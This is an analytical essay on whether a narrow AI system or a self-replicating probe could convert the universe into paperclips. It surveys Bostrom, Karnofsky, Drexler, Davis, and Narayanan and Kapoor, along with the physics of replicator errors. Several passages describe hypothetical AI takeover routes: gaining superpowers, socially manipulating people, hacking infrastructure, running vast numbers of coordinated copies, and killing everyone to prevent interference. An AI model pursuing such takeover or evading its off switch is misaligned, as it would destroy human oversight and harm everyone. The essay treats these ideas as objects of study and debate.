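A singleton has no opponents on Earth, and the definition also excludes extraterrestrial ones. Bostrom states this assumption explicitly and acknowledges that we don't know whether we would meet any such opponents.

Internal coordination is easy to assume at the start but impossible to maintain by radio over such distances. A probe moving at a fraction *v* of the speed of light can eventually cover *vR*ₘₐₓ. To get a message home from a distance *R*₁, the outward journey and the returning signal must both fit within the same limit:

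*R*₁/*v* + *R*₁ = *R*ₘₐₓ

Signals from only 1/(1 + *v*)³ of the final volume can therefore ever reach the founders, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* puts this at half the volume if the civilisation expands at about 26% of the speed of light. The share falls to about 30% at half the speed of light and 13% at 99%. In a fast expansion, most colonies could never tell their founders what they had done. Coordination therefore has to be built into the probes before they leave, and whether it would last is a separate question.

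### Three systems with nobody in the way

Imagine three systems, each alone in a solar system like ours and trying to make as many paperclips as possible: a united humanity, an AI that only does engineering, and a replicator that follows a fixed plan. Each starts building factories on Mercury, but abrasive dust ruins the bearings within a few years, before the factories can copy themselves.

Humanity would start with the least suitable equipment, since we can't yet build a factory that copies itself. But if a factory's bearings kept wearing out, people would notice, argue about the cause and try other designs. If they failed for three centuries, they could train more engineers. They might also find that the bearings were a minor problem and the site was a mistake. The doubtful assumption is that they would cooperate on making paperclips for thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg think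 such focus on a single goal is socially unlikely, though they expect an expanding civilisation to have spare resources it could divert to colonisation.

Bostrom describes a specialised engineering AI that invents molecular machinery from a user's fairly general description of what the machinery should do. But he doubts that the AI could be so good at technology without broader abilities, because it might need to interpret requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

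Removing the opposition may also remove the user. The AI would then have to notice for itself when the factories stop, decide that the bearings matter more than a shortage of nickel, and recognise when a new design has made something else worse. An AI that can do all this for any problem that arises is no longer very narrow. If helpful people do it instead, the AI and the people together form the system that exceeds the threshold.

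The replicator can't redesign anything, so it will fail on Mercury unless its plan includes a bearing that survives the dust. With a complete plan, it would start with more direct reach than humanity has. It could exceed the threshold with almost no intelligence of its own, because its designers would already have done the inventing.

Humanity is therefore the best case for doing without superintelligence, because it can correct mistakes that nobody anticipated and has plenty of time. Together with Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering, Bostrom's argument is the strongest published support for the view that superintelligence is unnecessary. His argument supports Pearce's claim about narrow systems less strongly, because the narrow candidates succeed only if they rely on the judgement of their designers or users, or develop their own.

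The argument also doesn't explain how a system comes to be unopposed. Bostrom describes one attempt to bring humanity a little closer to being a singleton, the Baruch plan of 1946. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly and placed uranium and thorium mining under an international agency, and the great powers would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other countries could outvote him. The plan's failure suggests that people may also find it hard to agree on what to do with the universe.

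A machine would have no such disagreements with itself, but it would start out among people who might object to its plans. Bostrom points out that an agent's power then depends on how its abilities compare with its rivals', which the threshold doesn't measure. If he is right that present-day humanity is already above the threshold, a machine could exceed it too and still lose to us.

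## Could a narrow system invent the machinery and overcome opposition?

Before a conversion can spread through space, somebody or something has to invent a working self-replicating probe. Meanwhile, people who object to the project may try to stop it.

Inventing the machinery and overcoming opposition require different abilities. A fixed procedure can solve an engineering problem for good because chemistry doesn't change, so a method that refines nickel this year will also work next year. But a fixed procedure may fail against people as soon as they understand it, because they change their behaviour in response. For example, an unbeatable trading program would still lose if the world closed its stock exchanges.

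Some projects would have to invent the machinery or overcome opposition, but not both. A world government that had decided to fill space with utilitronium would have to invent the probe but might meet little resistance. A group that stole a finished design could skip that step, though it might have many enemies.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that might be especially important to an AI trying to take control of the world. The descriptions below follow *Superintelligence 8*, and the last column applies them to the two hurdles.

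| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Both hurdles, indirectly |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Mainly opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and influencing what people do | Opposition |
| Hacking | Taking money, hardware and infrastructure | Mainly opposition |
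| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | Both hurdles |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else | Both hurdles |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that designed better engines than any living engineer would not qualify if all the world's engineers, working together with their own software, could still do better. Because the standard is relative, an AI could lose a superpower without getting worse if everyone else improved.

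Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with intelligence amplification. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can help improve its own design, and it gets better at this until it does most of the design work itself. Along the way it perhaps develops whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then makes and carries out a long-term plan, possibly killing everyone at the start so that nobody can interfere.

The important step for a narrow system is using one superpower to gain the others. Suppose a system is brilliant at AI research and hopeless with people. It would first have to work out that people stood between it and its goal. Then it could collect examples of human behaviour, train a new program on them and check whether the program's predictions came true. It would be good at the training, but recognising which skills it lacks is a different ability, and a system without a wider understanding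 of its situation might never do it.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which is about programming ability instead of intelligence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) Chalmers argues that if we can build systems that program better than we do, those systems should be able to build even better programmers. If programming ability also correlates with other kinds of reasoning, those should improve rapidly too, unless something prevents it. MIRI finds this plausible but treats it as an open question whether the other abilities would keep up or lag far behind.

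MIRI's discussion of computer vision suggests that the answer might depend on how easy it is to recognise progress. A blind AI might be able to invent computer vision for us, because it is easy to tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles. Progress on ethical questions is harder to recognise, since people disagree about the answers. By the same reasoning, a strong AI researcher could probably learn metallurgy more easily than grand strategy, because it can test an alloy thousands of times but can't rehearse a conflict with all of humanity. A failed attempt would also put everyone on guard.

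A system that learned all six superpowers itself would no longer be narrow in competence, though it could still be narrow in the other two senses. It is less clear whether a system would still be narrow if it put each skill into a separate program. A system that builds one program for metallurgy and another for negotiation may still know only AI research. Each program is then a specialist, but the group can do far more than any member, just as an airline can fly passengers to Tokyo although no employee could do it alone. If having only specialist members made the group a narrow system, the airline would be one too.

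We couldn't tell from a high test score which kind of system we had. MIRI quotes Bostrom's remark that if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult. It might only have a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering intelligence test questions.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) doubts that superpowers would follow from intelligence at all. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that evolution had already produced a much larger increase before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it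 compared to us as an elephant does to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

Davis also objects that Bostrom's superintelligence is practically omnipotent. In a very short time, it develops technology and powers of manipulation far beyond anything that exists, and it outwits eight billion people who don't want to be exterminated. Davis thinks Bostrom assumes these results instead of showing how intelligence would produce them.

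According to MIRI, an AI would not need to be omnipotent, and Bostrom never claims it would be. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though our power has limits. MIRI also thinks the elephant is a poor comparison because a machine could differ from us in ways that elephants and mice don't differ from each other. Bostrom estimates that physics allows a machine to run at least a million times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months.

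Davis is unimpressed by speed because it only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can in ten times the time. That is true, and it explains why a patient civilisation with no opponents might not need fast minds. But time matters a great deal in a contest, because the side that finishes its weapons first may stop the other side from finishing.

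How much time speed saves depends on what the work consists of. Suppose that inventing a replicator takes *H* years of thinking at human speed and *E* years of experiments that nobody can hurry. A machine that thinks *s* times as fast as a human needs

*T* = *H*/*s* + *E*

Suppose a project would take humans 40 years of thinking and 10 years of experiments, figures chosen only for illustration. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as us would finish in 14 years, and one that thinks a million times as fast would finish in 10 years and 21 minutes. After the first large gain in speed, most of the remaining time goes on experiments.

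MIRI accepts the general point. If a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than thinking about the results, and people could more easily monitor what the AI was doing. Developing a replicator would probably involve many such delays. To learn how abrasive dust wears down a bearing over five years, an engineer has to wait five years, find a reliable way to speed up the wear, or know enough physics to simulate it. Better thinking could reduce *E* by making the simulations more accurate and the experiments more informative, but nobody knows by how much.

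Bostrom points to our ability to pass on culture as a source of human power. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asked why general intelligence should get the credit for this ability, when perhaps we just became better at storing and communicating information. Another commenter listed three possible explanations from the research: using symbols, handling structures nested inside other structures, and sharing intentions with other people.

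If one of these is right, a fairly specific ability made us powerful, which gives some support to the idea that a narrow system could go far. But that ability let us accumulate knowledge of farming, war, metals and law over thousands of years, so it was narrow only at the beginning, like Bostrom's AI researcher.

Davis's objection means that anyone who says a machine could overpower us has to explain which abilities would let it do so, and how, though it doesn't prove that a machine couldn't. This is harder to explain for a narrow system than for a general one. If a mind that outdoes us at nearly everything might still fail, then one that outdoes us at only a few things has a worse chance, unless those things happen to decide the outcome.

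Davis argues that an AI trying to manipulate people would need a good understanding of what they consider moral, because seeming completely amoral would put it at a great disadvantage. A narrow system might lack that understanding. If it had no grasp of what its goal means to us, it would need some other way to predict what we will accept.

### A general planner or a collection of specialists

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold that feats such as inventing a replicator require general planning ability. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards a chosen outcome. They argue that training an AI to succeed at long, difficult tasks also trains it to keep pursuing an outcome when the obvious path is blocked, because such tasks require it.

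*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, uses a simpler illustration. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds. A human can learn to build both by watching them.

The case for a general planner is strongest when problems in different fields affect one another. If a probe can't obtain molybdenum, its designers have to change the reactor. The new reactor may give off more heat, which requires bigger radiators, which leaves less mass for the braking rocket. A reactor specialist could solve the molybdenum problem in a way that leaves the probe unable to brake. Something has to consider the whole design and decide which requirement to relax.

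On this account, a system that could invent the replicator would also be well equipped to deal with opposition, because a general planner takes into account the things that affect whether its plan succeeds, including a person who wants to cut off its power.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, proposes a different way to get the same engineering done. He observes that most AI systems provide services such as translation or image recognition, yet he thinks writers on AI have assumed that advanced AI would be a mind with plans of its own. He argues that a large enough collection of services could do anything a general agent could do for us, including developing new services when the old ones weren't adequate.

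His main argument is that advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, a step at a time. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate that too. This never requires a single machine that rewrites itself. One service could interpret what a customer wants, and others could suggest designs, ask for clarification, build the product, test it and monitor it in use. Some services would only coordinate the others.

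Drexler's example of a translation service shows that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. A translation system would do better work if it knew a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. It could have superhuman knowledge of all these subjects and still only translate texts. Calling such a system simply "narrow" or "general" would therefore be misleading.

A defender of general planning can reply that the coordinating service is itself a general planner. If it can predict that a molybdenum shortage will eventually affect the braking rocket, it has the ability that Yudkowsky and Soares say is necessary. Drexler answers that organisations already work this way, and that they have today's superhuman abilities because people in them divide up both the knowledge and the labour. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can build an airliner even though no engineer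 understands every part of it.

That answer is convincing for products that resemble earlier ones, because the manufacturer already knows which departments have to talk to each other, but less so for the first machine of a new kind. Drexler himself expected people to keep supplying the fundamental innovations "for some time to come", and to decide where the automated searches should look.

Existing research offers evidence on both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, transformed a field though it can do little else. But scientists decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions. In mathematics, general systems have quickly caught up with specialised ones. In 2024 DeepMind used two specialised programs to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the questions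 into a formal language. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language.

Neither example is much like inventing a replicator, because protein prediction had many solved cases to learn from and mathematicians can check a proof without building anything. The Olympiad results do suggest that a broad system can be at least as good as a specialist at the specialist's task, so, apart from safety, people who want a replicator may have little reason to avoid broad systems.

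Even if Drexler is right, his argument doesn't show that something less than superintelligence would be enough. He describes the services as reaching a superintelligent level and calls the whole arrangement a model of general intelligence. He thinks only that it doesn't require an agent that has all those abilities and uses them for its own ends.

### Numbers against institutions

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overcome human opposition without being superintelligent. He assumes here, without arguing for it, that people have built AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks how the conflict would go.

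He relies on the difference between what it costs to create an AI and what it costs to run one. Once developers have trained the first human-level AI, they can use the same computers to run copies of it:

number of copies = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

In a simplified example based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, and its creators can run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve American troops, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions.

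Each copy has roughly the abilities of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader who works from home. Karnofsky compares them to an enormous population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. He expects people could hinder them by switching off servers, but doubts this would be enough.

The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is his stipulation that the AIs agree on a plan. Several hundred million people with doctorates would not agree on one. Copies of one system might agree more easily than people do, since they start with the same goals. If they didn't agree, some of them could end up helping us against the others.

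The argument also doesn't support the claim that a narrow system would be enough. Copying a system adds no new skills, so a hundred million copies of a chess engine could still only play chess. Karnofsky's AIs are dangerous because each one can do more or less any intellectual job, so they can research weapons, run factories and react when people change tactics. His argument supports the view that superintelligence is unnecessary, at least if we don't count the whole population of AIs as one superintelligence.

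The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that skill leads to power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls "intelligence" a slippery concept, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to divide it into capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is what its position allows it to change. A brilliant prisoner, for example, may have great capability but very little power.

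In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a new AI ability affects the world only after a long series of steps. Companies have to turn the ability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Many limits on an AI's power are therefore outside the system, and it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Writing better code doesn't give it a mine, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence.

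They also reject the usual comparison between an AI and an unaided human brain. People work in teams and use tools, including AI, so advances in AI can also strengthen the people opposing an AI system. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting seems better founded than the one about persuasion. Even a perfect reasoner can't use information that doesn't exist yet, but a system that talks to millions of people can find out what persuades them.

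How far external limits protect us depends on whether they are physical or enforced by people. A slow chemical reaction is slow for everyone, but a licensing rule restrains an AI only while people enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, so their position is partly a recommendation. Karnofsky considers what would happen if a very large population of AIs stopped cooperating with the arrangements that contain it. We can't answer that from the history of slow technology adoption, because those technologies had no plans of their own.

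People may also fail to maintain the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever mistakes would have serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with the case of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. After X released an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours producing abuse. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. The case doesn't refute the prediction, because a chatbot's mistakes are less dangerous than a nuclear power station's, but it does show that bad publicity is not always enough to make a company careful.

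By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing about AI risk with a writer who accepted much of their view of the economy. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he finds that AI's economic effects so far are what one would expect from a normal general-purpose technology. He is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological threats, and thinks they justify restricting what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

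In a discussion of *The Problem*, a statement of the case for AI danger, a commenter argued that several years of roughly human-level AI would greatly change the situation in which a far superhuman one arrived, because people would have capable systems to help them prepare. Drexler similarly argues that superintelligent-level services could strengthen our defences before any dangerous agent existed. But Karnofsky doesn't find a balance of power between AIs reassuring, because it helps us only if enough of them stay on our side.

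Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. They also decline to look beyond a world in which AI is much more advanced than it is today, and a conversion that takes billions of years lies far outside that period. Their argument is a good reason to expect the early stages to be slow and visible, but a weaker one to think nobody could ever complete them.

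### A specialised system does everything itself

The most ambitious form of Pearce's claim requires a narrow system to invent the replicator, overcome the opposition and launch the probes without help. None of the four answers supports this. Yudkowsky and Soares think the task needs a general planner, and Karnofsky's AIs are general by definition. Drexler's specialists work as a group and take instructions from people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even a very capable system would have the power to do this. Bostrom's argument that one superpower can lead to the rest comes closest, but the system he describes becomes broad before it succeeds.

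The discussion of *Superintelligence 8* includes some narrow systems that might get further than most. One commenter worried about a military planning system, since people inside a national army might follow its advice until it was too late to stop. Another found an AI that ran a conglomerate of driverless lorries, trains, ships and planes more alarming than a trading program, because the shipping AI would know how to act in the physical world.

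In each case, people supply what the AI lacks. Soldiers carry out the planner's orders, and the shipping company has lawyers to deal with its customers. The same discussion includes the suggestion that a very rich trading program could gain power by hiring workers. It might then hire engineers to design a replicator, even if it couldn't understand their reports. But the engineers would be doing the general thinking, and they could ask what the replicator was for.

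### A general AI builds the replicator

A general AI could instead design the narrow probes, overcome any opposition, and then release them. Yudkowsky and Soares's view fits this route best, because the same planning ability helps with both the design and the opposition. Karnofsky's argument supports a version without superintelligence, in which hundreds of millions of human-level AIs divide up the research and outnumber their opponents.

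Davis's objection and Narayanan and Kapoor's both apply fully here, because the AI has to use its intelligence to obtain laboratories, factories and launch sites on a planet that belongs to people. Davis thinks we could also take some simple precautions, such as keeping power grids and nuclear weapons under conventional programs whose behaviour we understand well, and fitting any potentially dangerous machine with an off switch that it can't block. He would not object to stopping AI research far short of human-level intelligence.

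A general AI that overcame these obstacles might send copies of itself instead of narrow probes, because the copies would cope better with an unfamiliar star. But narrow probes would be lighter and easier to make from local materials, and the AI might prefer descendants that could never become rivals.

### People design and release it

People could do the inventing themselves, with or without AI services, and then release a replicator that has no general intelligence. Drexler's argument is most useful to Pearce here, because if collections of specialised services can do advanced engineering on request, people could have a replicator designed without first creating a superintelligent agent. Drexler warns that such services could empower bad actors, and says his approach draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them.

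Narayanan and Kapoor's limits would slow this project but might not prevent it. A government that wanted a replicator could change the regulations, buy the land and pay for decades of testing. Davis's doubts about whether intelligence brings power hardly apply, because the people in charge would already be powerful.

The opposition would come from other people, and it would meet a machine that couldn't change its tactics. Imagine that the replicators double in number over each period, and that their opponents then destroy a fraction *f* of them. The population changes from *N* to

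2(1 − *f*)*N*

If the opponents destroy more than half of the machines in each doubling period, the population shrinks. At 90%, a million machines would be gone after nine periods. For large factories that take six months to copy themselves, that is four and a half years, and such factories would not be hard to find. Microscopic machines that doubled every day would be a much harder target, since people would have to find and destroy more than half of them daily.

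Smallpox gives some idea of how such a contest can go. The virus had no intelligence, yet it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. People eradicated it because they could change their methods faster than it could change. They learned how it spread and vaccinated against it, and it never evolved resistance to the vaccine.

Bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics without understanding them. They copy themselves with small errors, and occasionally an error produces a strain that survives the drug. A replicator that varied in the same way might overcome its opponents without any intelligence, but the surviving machines might no longer make what their makers designed them to make.

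## Could a narrow system stay on course for billions of years?

To convert the accessible universe into one substance, a probe's distant descendants must still make the chosen product, even in galaxies that have never exchanged a signal. This is a stricter requirement than bacteria face when they evolve drug resistance. Bacteria only have to keep multiplying, so they can change without failing.

### Tools that make worse tools

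A probe could fail even if its instructions stayed perfect. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Axel Kowald compares probes with living cells. A cell's ribosomes build its proteins, including those in new ribosomes, so a slightly inaccurate ribosome builds slightly faulty ribosomes, which make more mistakes. If accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

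A probe's tools also make the next probe's tools, and every cut and weld is a little off. Kowald illustrates the danger with a toy model:

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d)

*S* is how well a probe of generation *n* works, *q* is the share of function that survives each copying, and *T* is the time a probe takes to copy itself. Copying stops when *S* falls to *S*_d, and *k* sets the overall copying speed. Kowald assumes that probes lose 5% of their function per generation, break down when 10% is left, and initially take 500 years to copy themselves. They break down after 45 generations. If they travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars five light-years apart, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years, and they never get beyond 225 light-years. Without copying errors, they would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

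The model can't show that breakdown is likely, because any value of *q* below 1 guarantees it. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to copy itself indefinitely, but argues that they wouldn't want to. Greater accuracy means more inspections, more rejected parts and slower copying, and he thinks beings who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars.

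That might explain why we haven't found any alien probes, but it is a weak objection to universe-scale conversion. Anyone who attempts the conversion cares about results billions of years away, so they have a reason to build in the extra accuracy. The danger would be greater if somebody reused a probe from a more modest project. Barlow's probes, which travel about 100 light-years per generation, need roughly 1,000 generations to explore the galaxy. At Kowald's rate of decay, they would stop spreading after about 4,500 light-years.

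A probe can also avoid inheriting its parent's inaccuracies by checking its tools against something that doesn't wear out. Light emitted by a particular kind of atom has the same wavelength in every galaxy, so a machine can measure lengths against it. Machinists make flat plates from three rough ones by grinding them against each other in turn. A fixed procedure could include both techniques.

Ageing may be a harder problem. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), a metallurgist suspects that ageing materials and gaps in the manufacturing process will limit such probes, and asks whether any materials could survive a voyage of more than 10,000 years. A voyage to a distant galaxy would take billions of years. Even perfect instructions won't help a probe if its tools have crumbled by the time it arrives.

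### Copying the instructions

The instructions are easier to protect than physical parts such as bearings, which can be slightly the wrong size. The instructions are digital, so each bit is either right or wrong, and a machine with a correct copy can restore them exactly.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital error correction could preserve a detailed goal for millions or even trillions of years. They discuss institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. But a much simpler machine could use the same storage methods, the most basic of which is to keep several copies of the data and take a majority vote on each bit.

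Suppose, purely for illustration, that a probe's design takes up 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) and that copying introduces one error per 10⁹ bits. Without protection, each new probe gains about 1,000 errors. Now suppose that:

- the parent makes *N* independently stored copies of the design, and errors in one copy have no connection with errors in another;
- the voting never goes wrong;
- the new probe starts with *N* clean copies of whatever version wins the vote.

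A bit then comes out wrong only if a majority of the copies, *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 or more, have an error in the same place. The expected number of errors per generation is about

10¹² × C(*N*, *m*) × (10⁻⁹)ᵐ

where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* copies out of *N*. With three copies, this is 10¹² × 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. With five, it is 10¹² × 10 × 10⁻²⁷, or 10⁻¹⁴.

A machine that replaced itself once a century would go through 10⁸ generations in ten billion years. In that time, an unprotected design would gain about 10¹¹ errors, enough to spoil roughly a tenth of the design. With three copies, it would gain about 300 errors. With five, the chance of even one error would be about one in a million.

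Errors can also occur while the design is stored in memory. In an online comment, Finnveden estimated that a petabyte of data, 8,000 times as much as in the example, would have about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error if five copies were kept. His scheme corrects the copies against each other once a day, so it needs a working computer and power throughout, and a probe coasting between galaxies might have neither.

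### One lineage or all of them

The calculation so far follows a single line of descent. Converting the accessible universe would involve an enormous number of such lines, and an error in any of them could start a population of altered machines.

Barlow estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 4 × 10¹¹ replicators, and cites the observation that this is far fewer than the 10¹⁶ or so cell divisions in a human lifetime. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because some of those divisions lead to cancer. Conversion would also require much more copying than exploration. If each of the 2 × 10²⁰ stars within reach had a planet like Mercury, and 100-tonne factories copied themselves until their total mass equalled that of all these planets, there would be about 7 × 10³⁸ factories.

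| Stored copies of the design | Expected errors per copying | Along one lineage of 10⁸ generations | Across all 7 × 10³⁸ factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁴¹ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 2 × 10³³ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 13 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |

Five copies are ample for one lineage but far too few for the whole project, which would still produce 7 × 10²⁴ errors. Most would be harmless or would break the machine, but some would probably do neither. Keeping thirteen copies of the design would solve this, and they would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single present-day hard drive.

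### Flaws that every copy shares

The last figure in the table is unreliable, because the assumption that errors are independent would fail long before the odds became that small. A meteorite or an electrical fault could damage all thirteen copies at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same qualification, and recommend storing the information in many distant places so that no local accident can destroy it all.

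Distance doesn't help if the mistake was in the original design, because every copy has it and the vote preserves it. For example, if a probe's clock counts nanoseconds with a signed 64-bit integer, the counter runs out after 292 years. Engineers could test the probe for a century without seeing anything wrong, and then every probe would fail in its 293rd year of flight. Some computers today have a similar fault and will misread the date in January 2038 unless somebody updates them.

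One precaution is to use several designs written by separate teams, since these are less likely to share a mistake. Some airliners have different kinds of flight computer for this reason. But different designs will probably spread at different speeds, so the fastest may take most of the territory. This wouldn't matter if all the designs had the same goal and kept it.

### Copies that spread instead of converting

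Barlow suggests building in a limit on the number of generations as a safety measure. If an error removed the limit from one copy, its descendants would keep multiplying after the others had stopped. A converter needs a similar instruction, because its factories must eventually stop copying themselves and start making paperclips. A factory that lost this instruction would keep copying itself, and could use finished paperclips as raw material, since they are already refined steel.

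The economist Robin Hanson argues that selection of this kind could shape the whole frontier of an expanding civilisation. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts independently, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first gets it. If some colonists find a way to move faster without dying out, their descendants become the new frontier. Eventually everyone at the frontier travels at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain, whatever their ancestors wanted. They launch vast numbers of probes from each star, and on average only one survives to colonise another.

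Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would skip slow projects such as extracting a star's mass. In our solar system, that would leave nearly all the matter unconverted.

Bostrom raises a related worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything we care about. Minds that devoted no resources to pleasure or play, for example, might outcompete minds that did. Probes that made paperclips would be at a similar disadvantage, because steel used for paperclips can't be used to build more probes. Bostrom's remedy is global coordination, which a singleton could provide.

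Selection requires variation, though, and it is unclear how much there would be. When a correspondent suggested that mutations would produce "squatters" who stayed behind the pioneers, Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that this sounded plausible but that he didn't know how much such machines would mutate. If error correction works as well as Finnveden and his colleagues expect, copying would produce almost no variation. But it would also preserve any initial differences, so if rival groups on Earth launched their own probes, those that spread fastest could still crowd out the rest. Hanson (2008) says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

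The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper about settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives evolutionary pressure many generations to act. If the probes instead fly directly from our solar system to other galaxies, few generations separate the first launch from the last arrival. Selection would then have little effect on the journey between galaxies, although it could still act as the probes spread within each one.

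A converter can also avoid most of the disadvantage by spreading first and converting later. Until it has occupied all the territory it can reach, a machine whose final goal is paperclips can behave exactly like one whose only goal is to spread. A programmer could write this as a rule, though the machine would need a way to detect when the competition was over. A converter that fell behind might still get most of what the frontier left unused. Hanson allows for slower waves that exploit the remaining resources, and he estimates that a second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first's speed would reach about half the volume.

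### Meeting another civilisation

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be more powerful than ours when we first meet them. They cite modelling which suggests that we probably won't see one for billions of years. Converting the accessible universe also takes billions of years, so the system doing it could well meet one.

Ellery describes how the prisoner's dilemma could apply to such a meeting. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If two civilisations know nothing about each other and expect to meet only once, this reasoning leads each to try to destroy the other. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* reports the researcher Duncan Forgan's idea that fighting between probes could explain why we don't see any.

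If defending territory turned out to be much easier than attacking it, each side might keep what it had without a war, leaving the conversion to paperclips incomplete. Finnveden and his colleagues note that in about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will have made it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. If one system controlled such a group of galaxies by then, it would never face outsiders again.

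A narrow replicator would be at a particular disadvantage before then. An opponent that captured one probe could study its design and learn how all the others would behave. Better error correction would make this worse, because the opponent could be more certain that the next probe had the same weakness. The replicator's best defence would be to arrive first in overwhelming numbers.

### Would rigidity help?

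Learning can cause a general system's goals to drift, a risk that a rigid replicator doesn't face. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, error correction protects stored data and ensures that programs run correctly, but it can't prevent changes caused by correctly processing new information. An AI might define its goal using concepts that it later revises. For example, a paperclip-making AI that learned to build usable objects out of a few thousand atoms would have to decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper was still a paperclip. If it decided that such objects counted, it might fill a galaxy with things that its designers wouldn't recognise.

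The solutions to goal drift that Finnveden and his colleagues propose require a good deal of intelligence. An institution could store the original AI and start a fresh copy whenever it had to interpret the goal in a new situation. It could give several copies different information and compare their answers, or have systems that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot. It could also forbid lines of thought that seemed likely to change its values. The researchers think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside, but they admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. They assume AI of roughly human ability, see no need for superintelligence, and say that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

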